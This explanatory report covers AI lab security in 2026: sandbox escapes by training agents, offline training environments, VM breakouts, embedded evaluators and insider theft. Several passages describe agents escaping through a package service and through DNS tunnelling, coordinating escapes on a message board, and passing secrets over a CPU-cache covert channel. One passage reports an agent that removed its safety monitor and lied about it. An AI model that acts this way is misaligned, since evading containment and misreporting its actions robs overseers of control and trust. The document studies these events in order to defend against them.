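If sandboxes can send requests to a service that can reach the internet, a flaw in the service can connect any of them to the internet. Lampson's condition for total isolation, that a confined program call no other program, rules out such a service. OpenAI had restricted what each sandbox could reach directly, but the sandboxes depended on a service with more access than they had.

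Sharing also lets each agent benefit from the others' attempts. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way through the service, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and that agent can then tell all the others on a message board. If the agents couldn't communicate, each would have to find the flaw for itself.

A developer can reduce this risk by loading approved packages into the service in advance and removing the service's connection to the internet. An agent that took over the service could not then use it to reach the internet directly. Read-only access would make it harder for agents to leave notes, and a separate login for each sandbox would help show which agent did what. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment entirely.

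In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported a case with a better outcome, in which a sandbox with no route out blocked a model's attempted upload. The cause of the attempt is disputed, but that matters less for judging the sandbox than for judging the model, because the lack of a route stops an upload whatever its cause.

### The escape of 20 September

A few weeks after publishing its account of the July incident, OpenAI had another escape through a supporting service. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to contact search engines directly failed.

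The agent then found a gap in the sandbox's domain name system (DNS), the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. OpenAI had misconfigured the service so that it passed requests outside the sandbox. DNS requests are short and look harmless, but they and their replies contain text, so the agent used them to send questions to a public chatbot.

Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it, but the automatic shutdown system failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours, until staff cancelled the run by hand. That is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed for resolving its most severe alerts, although it isn't clear that this alert was one of them.

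OpenAI then blocked this route at two independent layers and limited DNS requests to approved websites and record types. It also decided not to resume training that model.

### A stored copy of the web

On 23 October OpenAI published its new approach, under which it does all training and most testing of its most advanced models without live internet access. The company describes the DNS escape as a way out of its "offline world", so it had already built at least part of this system by September.

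That offline world is a large, indexed collection of saved web pages and simulated websites. Agents still have browsers, coding tools and applications, so they can learn to search and navigate. They may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. If an agent attacks a copied website, the real one is unaffected. But stored copies go out of date and can't fully reproduce how live websites respond.

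Several barriers surround the agents:

- The sandbox itself is a restricted container, which limits the files and functions that a program can use.
- The container runs in a lightweight virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a program that breaks out of the container still hasn't reached the real machine.
- A network perimeter outside the virtual machine filters traffic and divides the internal network into sections. OpenAI's technical report adds that the sandbox and the wider cluster enforce separate network limits, and that other controls should prevent an agent from changing them.

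Other software checks identities and is supposed to stop a run when it detects dangerous activity. The environment isn't completely cut off, because staff need some connections to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

Anthropic took a similar step about two weeks earlier, when it began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, according to InfoCom. The reports don't describe how it limits access or whether it blocks access completely.

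### Why a virtual machine is not enough

Security researchers have long studied dangerous software in virtual machines, assuming it would very rarely get out. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) tested that assumption for the security company Trail of Bits. He gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber access to an ordinary virtual machine on his own computer and told it to break out and read a file.

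Dinaburg counts three escapes. In the first, the agent used a recently disclosed flaw but crashed the host computer before it could read the file, so this was closer to a near miss. After he updated his system, the agent got out through flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached his version of Linux. He then rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code. The agent worked for hours with little help and escaped a third time, using several flaws that nobody had reported.

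This was one person's development machine, with an older version of Linux and some processor protections switched off. Dinaburg also started the agent from outside the virtual machine because he expected escape attempts to crash it. A company that specialises in isolation could build a more secure setup. But poor maintenance does not easily explain the last escape, because no update existed for flaws that nobody knew about. Dinaburg concludes that a virtual machine alone can no longer be assumed to hold a sufficiently advanced agent.

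The agent was following instructions, so the test doesn't show how often a model would try to escape unprompted. The July incident is better evidence of that. Agents in that incident also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Outgoing network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet from there, but it then got through using Artifactory, a service the controls allowed it to use.

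### What OpenAI's own attackers found

After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure. The agents ran on the OpenAI models with the strongest hacking skills and were given source code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

The agents escaped from virtual machines and found previously unknown software flaws. One flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, affected other common software for running web services. OpenAI used the results to strengthen its defences and contributed fixes to the public projects. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

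In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This is narrower than saying there was no route, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists "novel paths to the internet" among the agents' discoveries. The claim therefore relies partly on monitors noticing an escape and on a person or an automatic system stopping it in time. In September the monitors noticed an escape, but the automatic stop failed.

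Agents on separate virtual machines also exchanged secrets without a network connection. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* explains that one agent removed selected data from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and another timed how long the data took to reload. Slow and fast reloads encoded a message, much as in Lampson's covert channel of 1973. Going offline does not prevent this, because both agents are on the same hardware. OpenAI added checks for this channel to its monitoring.

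The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's disclosure of another internal incident became public two days before the announcement. A GPT-6 Astra agent doing coding work had removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. This happened outside the offline training environment, but it is a reason to keep a monitor's controls out of the monitored model's reach.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented containment as the safeguard for models in research, with alignment tests and close monitoring for models that its staff use. (Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend.)

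### The cost in time and computing

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, had the longest interruptions because that is where agents practise with tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted some training for two weeks after the July incident. Its largest planned runs had still not restarted by 26 August. OpenAI also paused use of its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could execute code.

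After the September escape, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again and resumed on 1 October. By then it had stopped all work on the research model behind most of the July attack and on models derived from it. It moved staff from other projects to security and alignment. In August it acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

Monitoring will permanently use some of OpenAI's computing power, and the company has also reserved what it calls "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own environments. The results are now part of the safety case it uses to decide whether training and testing can go ahead. Whenever a new model is better at hacking, OpenAI will probably need to run a new round of attacks before it can trust the old barriers to contain that model.

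## 2000s to 2026: letting outsiders work inside the gate

OpenAI's account of the July incident is easier to trust because the company let METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt examine its records. A company that admits outsiders wants them to report what they learn without taking its secrets with them. Hospitals and statistics offices have dealt with a similar problem since at least the 2000s. Many admit approved researchers to data enclaves, from which only checked results may leave. In Britain these enclaves are usually called trusted research environments.

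### One project in a data enclave

In the early 2000s, staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics began sorting decisions about access under five headings, now known as the Five Safes.

| Heading | What the enclave's staff decide |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Whether the research is a proper use of the data |
| Safe people | Whether the researchers have the training to follow the rules, and will follow them |
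| Safe settings | Whether the system prevents unauthorised use |
| Safe data | How much identifying detail to remove from the records |
| Safe outputs | Whether the results could reveal something about a person |

Staff consider the five together. For example, they can leave more detail in the records if the setting is strict.

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether a sleeping pill makes older patients more likely to fall. In her application, she describes her question, the records she needs and the benefit to the public. Once a panel approves the project, she takes a course on confidentiality and signs an agreement. Staff remove names and addresses, replace patient numbers with codes and give her only the columns her question requires.

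She works through a remote desktop, which shows her the screen of a computer inside the enclave. She can run statistical software on the records, but she can't download them, paste text into an email or open a website. She could still photograph the screen at home, which is one reason the enclave's operators also check the people they admit.

When the epidemiologist has her results, she asks staff to release them. A checker looks for small groups, often using a rule of thumb that every figure in a table must cover at least ten people. The checker also compares tables. If one table counts 14 patients who fell in a district and another counts 13 after leaving out the only patient over 95, anyone with both tables can tell that this patient fell. The epidemiologist merges some age groups, and the checker releases the new version.

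### When the result is a model

This check works because a person can read a table. If the epidemiologist trains a model to predict falls, she will ask to take out a file containing millions of numbers, and no checker can tell by reading them whether they contain patients' records. The models trained on Yale's inpatient records reproduced protected information even though nobody had designed them to.

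A dishonest researcher could hide records in a model's weights. A million weights at 32 bits each hold 32 million bits, enough to record whether each of 32 million people was in the data. Using every bit this way would stop the model from working, but hiding less data would let it keep working and look normal.

Even if a model never repeats a record, an attacker may be able to tell that someone's record was in its training data, which is called membership inference. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker who knows a patient's details can enter them and compare the model's confidence with its confidence about similar people. If every record came from an HIV clinic, learning that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

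Staff can test for this by attacking the model themselves. They take some records that the researcher used for training and similar ones that she didn't, and see whether an attack can tell them apart. Average accuracy can hide a leak. If an attack identifies 20 unusual patients out of 10,000 with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, its average accuracy is only 50.1%, which looks harmless even though those 20 people are exposed.

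In 2022 a British research project called GRAIMATTER published guidance on releasing models from these environments. It recommended running simulated attacks on a model before release, and planning for release from the start so that staff can set aside records for testing. Some kinds of model need special care because they store training records by design. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by comparing them with stored patient records, so exporting the model also exports those records. An enclave can also keep a risky model inside and only let people query it, a form of structured access.

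Differential privacy is a stricter alternative that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model, usually by adding random noise during training. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and any set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 1, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a person was in the data by at most about 2.7. An attacker who thought the chance was 10% could raise that estimate to at most about 23%. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups of patients.

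### Training on data without being able to take it

In *DLBOX* (2025), Hur, Kim and colleagues propose controlling the training process instead of using differential privacy, which they consider too limited for general use. Their example is a healthcare start-up that rents MRI scans from a hospital and trains a model on another company's cloud. The hospital doesn't want the start-up to keep the scans, and the start-up doesn't want anyone else to see its training code.

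They describe training as a function *f* that turns records *x*₁ to *x*ₙ into a model, θ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The start-up writes *f*, and an ordinary system doesn't check that *f* trains anything, so the start-up could write a function that returns one of the scans and call the result a model. Even a function that reports only whether a certain scan is in the data, yes or no, leaks some information.

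The team considers it impossible to prevent all leaks, because a model that works must contain some information from its data. They therefore try to allow only honest training, which looks for patterns across all records and treats each record alike. DLBOX enforces three rules:

- Every record must go through the same preparation, such as rescaling or flipping an image.
- The code must calculate the model's error on every record in the same way, and derive the changes to the weights from that error.
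- The model may change only through those calculated changes, and they must cover all the records.

The hospital uses attestation to check that the right software is running in a trusted execution environment, then uploads its scans there. The start-up's code runs outside the protected area and receives only references to the scans. If the code requests the average of some scans, a trusted library calculates it inside the protected area and returns another reference, so the start-up never sees the average. DLBOX logs every operation on each record. At the end, it releases the model only if the record histories match and the code has followed the other rules.

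These rules stop the start-up from writing scans directly into the weights or giving chosen patients extra influence so that the model memorises them. In tests on image and language models, including GPT-2, DLBOX made training 4% slower on average.

This protection makes the developer's work less convenient. Engineers can't look at an odd scan to see why the model got it wrong, and they don't receive error messages that contain data. The hospital can allow exceptions, but each one gives the start-up another way to learn about the scans. Developers must also use certain standard training tools. Hur and colleagues exclude side channels, and their prototype relies on AMD's SEV-SNP, which later attacks broke by tampering with server memory.

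The rules also permit ordinary training, which can make a model memorise records, so the hospital would still need to test a model before releasing it. DLBOX is most useful against a developer who tries to steal the data, while the tests also cover accidental memorisation by an honest developer's model.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

AI companies face the reverse problem when outsiders examine their models. In earlier evaluations, outsiders often used an API. METR (2026) also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June 2026, with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its post.

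The next arrangement was closer to a data enclave. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. According to Reuters, the two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. They reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and control of its own agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had.

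The investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed the value of repeat visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit. Evaluators limited to two days might have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

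### Secrets against independence

People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that AI companies feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

Their fear is reasonable, because keeping a laptop on the premises doesn't stop anyone from remembering a method that fits into a few sentences. The main evaluators also work for several companies. METR's pilot at OpenAI ended on 11 August, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR began work at Anthropic the next day. The published accounts don't show that the same people did both, or that anyone passed on a secret. A ban on working at two companies at once would still allow such a move unless it also required a waiting period. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our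 first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, include "cool off periods".

Evaluators worry that a company can use confidentiality to control what they publish. In a data enclave, the person who checks an epidemiologist's tables protects patients' privacy and usually has no stake in whether a drug causes falls, but an AI company checks a report about its own failings. The information it wants to hide from competitors may also be what readers need to judge the risk.

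In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter from evaluators that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and may have conflicts of interest. A company that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time.

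Reviewers' concern about future access for outsiders can affect a report even if the company deletes very little. METR and Redwood said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was left out of the Hugging Face report. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

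Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

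### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave it interviews with staff and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

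METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Unlike in the OpenAI pilot, METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining exactly what was causing the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

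METR published an unwelcome judgement despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

They still can't check who is right. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion. Data enclaves can reduce this problem by letting a second approved researcher repeat an analysis on the same records. An AI company could likewise show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, although another outsider would then see the secret.

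### What the pledges had produced by December 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". The White House accord later that month also included independent evaluation, but with no details on how it should work.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. McCandlish said METR's study, the most detailed outside report on Anthropic that autumn, had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it.

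OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations could get access to model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and some staff, depending on what each assessment needed. The terms differ considerably, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and limits |
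|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
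| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Critics said this was much less than employees get. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack. If someone not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

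OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has a security reason to keep Slack closed, because the 2023 hacker found details of GPT-4 there. But an evaluator with access to Slack might learn what worries staff, including problems that nobody thought to put in the official documents.

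Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't say whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

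Employees may still hesitate to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

The assessments also cover a narrow range of subjects. thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and that METR had asked to study internal incidents. An evaluator with excellent access to one training run might learn nothing about a failure elsewhere in the company. Under the pledges, credible teams had gained real access to some internal systems by December, but not the employee-level access Altman had promised.

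### Contractors and partners

The documented leaks through outside partners came from an early Mistral customer and from a contractor whose access intruders reportedly used to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Neither leak involved embedded evaluators. Anthropic could cut off further access by closing the contractor's account, but Mistral had no way to recall the leaked file.

OpenAI's close supervision would be hard to extend to every partner. OpenAI accompanied two evaluators for three weeks, but a contractor may need daily access for months. If 200 outside accounts each had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 87%. Careful selection of partners would lower that figure, but the developer would still have to limit what any one account could reach.

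## 2022 to 2026: insiders, and secrets that fit in a conversation

A developer can limit what a contractor's account can access, but its own researchers need broad access to do their jobs, and they remember much of what they learn. The best-known insider cases at AI companies involve confidential files and a hidden microphone, and none is a proven theft of a leading model's weights.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

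Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, copied confidential files from the company's network to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

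The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the engineer, Ding, stole thousands of pages for the benefit of China. According to the indictment, the files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. The files could help a company build machines for training models, but they weren't enough to run a Google model. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports that Ding was secretly working for two Chinese companies.

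Ding's job gave him access to the files. According to the indictment, he pasted text from them into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account on Google's cloud service. Software that detects known documents leaving the network would probably have missed the PDFs, since they were new files going to a familiar address. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

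A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him either. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. As plain text, that is about 6 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in 48 seconds. A one-terabyte weight file would take 93 days over the same connection.

### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

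In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in California, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month, a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or other competitors. Such an order protects the company while the case proceeds, but doesn't establish that he took anything.

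On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who was then an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room.

According to a court filing described in The Indian Express, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He allegedly looked up who was most likely to meet Saudi ministers, and often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a new AI company. These are accusations, not findings of guilt, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

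The reported allegations don't involve weights, and the searches suggest as much interest in OpenAI's business dealings as in its research. But a recorder in the right room could also pick up a research method. An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text, which is less than a ten-millionth of a one-terabyte weight file. The recording doesn't have to cross the company's network, where a gated environment has most of its controls.

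### Why methods are harder to lock up than weights

A developer can order its staff to keep weights on a few servers and off their laptops. In their July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that the developer can isolate its methods in the same way. Researchers have to discuss a method to improve it, and many engineers may have to know it before the developer can use it.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its complexity, how many people need it, where they record it and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, while the general idea of having a model reason before answering is easy to notice. A method can give its owner an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years, and even the most valuable methods may be simple enough to steal easily.

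The team lists 44 routes to a company's insights, in the same nine categories as RAND's catalogue for weights. It took 38 of them from the earlier study and added six:

- surveillance from outside the workplace
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of an employee in conversation
- obtaining insights through former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later collects or leaks insights.

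Several of the 44 routes are open even to amateurs because they rely on the company's mistakes, such as an exposed password, a misconfigured system or a badly handled employee departure. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery and planted job candidates. They also worried about well-meaning employees who say too much at conferences.

These judgements come from 20 specialists, some with expertise in several areas. They answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the team combined the answers into a five-point scale. Three specialists knew about human intelligence attacks but only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how spies work than how much a restriction would slow a research team.

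### Five levels of protection for methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that looks for intruders on important machines | Very small |
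| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; formal exit procedures; whistleblower protection | Small |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Labelled documents, formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most state operations | Offline networks for sensitive work, strict travel rules, checks on what staff publish | Large |
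| ISL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | No remote work on protected methods, travel restrictions, living quarters on site | Changes how the whole company works |

Protecting a method also requires protecting any weights that could reveal it, but the two security levels don't have to match. A company that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights could protect them at SL4 and its methods at ISL2.

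The team expects security at the top levels to conflict more sharply with productivity for methods than for weights. A developer can put strict rules around the servers that hold a weight file and leave most offices unaffected. Rules for methods have to cover meetings, documents, phones and travel, because an idea can leak through any of them. The levels are meant for comparing options, and the team leaves it to companies to decide which methods deserve this protection.

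### A code repository that AI can read

Staff from many projects had access to OpenAI's shared code repository, which illustrates how hard it is to limit what each employee can see. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves, but The Indian Express points out that AI agents can now sift through that much material.

AI tools inside the company create a similar problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could show an employee material from a project they aren't cleared for. The employee might not realise it was restricted. A developer can limit the assistant to documents the person asking is allowed to open. This helps little if everyone can open nearly everything, so the company has to divide the repository first.

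Search tools also make it easier to combine scattered facts. One document might record a failed experiment, another might list the data a team ordered, and a third might show which project received more chips. None of them describes the new method, but together they could suggest what it is. An employee would need time and some luck to find and read all three, while an AI assistant could find them with one question.

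One of Reuters' sources supports OpenAI's claim that it restricts access to its most sensitive work. But three people familiar with the company's practices said it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

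In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux also reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. The report doesn't say how long they stayed or what they fixed.

### Outside researchers in internal systems

Outsiders who get into an employee's account can read whatever that employee can. Hacktron AI's researchers reached OpenAI's code repository this way in July 2026. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. It maintains that the repository contains no critical details of its models.

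KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that Cathedral Systems researchers, who were taking part in a programme for finding flaws, used third-party software to get into several of Anthropic's commercial, human resources and IT systems.

Cathedral emphasised that it had reached Slack discussions about models, while Anthropic said that nobody had compromised its source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

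Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic's list of what stayed safe doesn't include research methods that employees discuss in chat, which the Slack channels might have revealed. Cathedral sells security services, so it benefits from an impressive break-in, and its chief executive did not respond to Reuters. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the messages contained anything a competitor could use.

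OpenAI announced on 2 November that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's own defences, using OpenAI's models. It also raised its rewards for reporting security flaws. According to KultureGeek, average payments for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled, and an exceptional flaw could earn about $172,000 with bonuses. Prices for previously unknown flaws in other products, which give an idea of what competing buyers might pay, range from $10,000 to $2.5 million in figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite.

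### Dividing up the knowledge

Compartmentalisation limits how much one thief, spy or careless employee can reveal. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a version called "tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the project's "tent" before discussing the work in shared office space.

At ISL2, RAND's version is little more than this kind of habit. At ISL3, the company defines its compartments formally, gives them code names and lists who may enter each one. Its login system enforces the lists, and staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption, and the operating system stops even an administrator in one compartment from opening files in another. A spy who got a job at the company would then see only one area of research.

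ISL5 goes further by banning staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Information moves between these compartments only under rules for physical transfer, and each has its own suppliers. This separation is particularly awkward for AI research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Someone who knows a new way to clean data may need to work with someone who knows the design of the next model.

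The harm from these rules grows with the number of conversations they prevent. Forty researchers on one project form 780 pairs who could exchange ideas. If the company divides them into four compartments of ten, only 180 pairs can still talk freely, a fall of 77%. Most of the separated pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would have.

Compartments can also hide a danger from the people who need to deal with it. In OpenAI's July incident, one team had seen the agents' message board in May, but the people who repaired the package service didn't know about it. The published accounts don't attribute this to secrecy rules, but stricter compartments would make such gaps more likely unless a security team could see across them. That team would be a very attractive target for a spy.

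### Requiring a second person

Two-person authorisation suits weights better than methods. A company can make a computer refuse to copy a file until a second employee approves, but it can't make a researcher get approval before talking to a friend. For operations on protected weights, the SL5 draft suggests dividing a secret key between people so that no one can use it alone. RAND also requires two people or a team for access to the most sensitive methods at ISL4. This protects the documents, but people who have read them can still repeat what they remember.

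The arrangement is weaker if a dishonest employee can choose who approves. Suppose one in 200 authorised people would help him steal. If the company picks the approver at random, he has a 0.5% chance of getting an accomplice. If he can choose from 99 colleagues, the chance that at least one would help is about 39%, though he still has to find that person without being reported. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft therefore suggests rotating the duty.

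Every approval also interrupts someone. If 500 researchers each make two requests a week and each request takes an approver five minutes, approvals take about 83 hours of work a week. Waiting for approval is probably a bigger burden, especially at night or when few custodians are available. If tired approvers agree to everything, the process still causes delays but provides much less protection.

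### Five tiers of vetting

The SL5 draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this system the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances.

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
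| SenL-3 | More intensive than the lower tiers | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person authorisation |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews and intensive monitoring of work in compartments | Special custodian rules, including restrictions after leaving |

Even people at the lowest tier fill in a form modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone changes jobs or monitoring raises a concern. A company with 5,000 employees would have to repeat at least 3,300 checks a year.

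Ding's secret work for other companies would have broken a rule on second jobs, but such a rule only helps if the employee admits to the work or the company finds out some other way. A private employer can't consult intelligence files or ask a foreign bank about payments. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

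A new employee may also pass every check honestly and later fall into debt, become angry at a manager or face pressure on relatives abroad. Repeated checks address this, but 13 months is plenty of time to steal a method that fits on a page.

### Watching staff at work and when they leave

Monitoring is supposed to cover the time between checks. At ISL3, RAND's measures include controls on copying text or capturing the screen, and software that looks for unusual behaviour. Clipboard controls would have interfered with the first step in Ding's alleged method. He could have retyped the text or photographed the screen, but copying 2,000 pages that way would have taken much longer.

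Rare crimes are difficult to detect without accusing honest people. Suppose five of 5,000 employees are stealing secrets, and the software catches four of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others in a year, or about 100 people. Only about 4% of those flagged are thieves, so a flag can justify a closer look but not much more. Investigators would also need to keep those 100 people's names from circulating.

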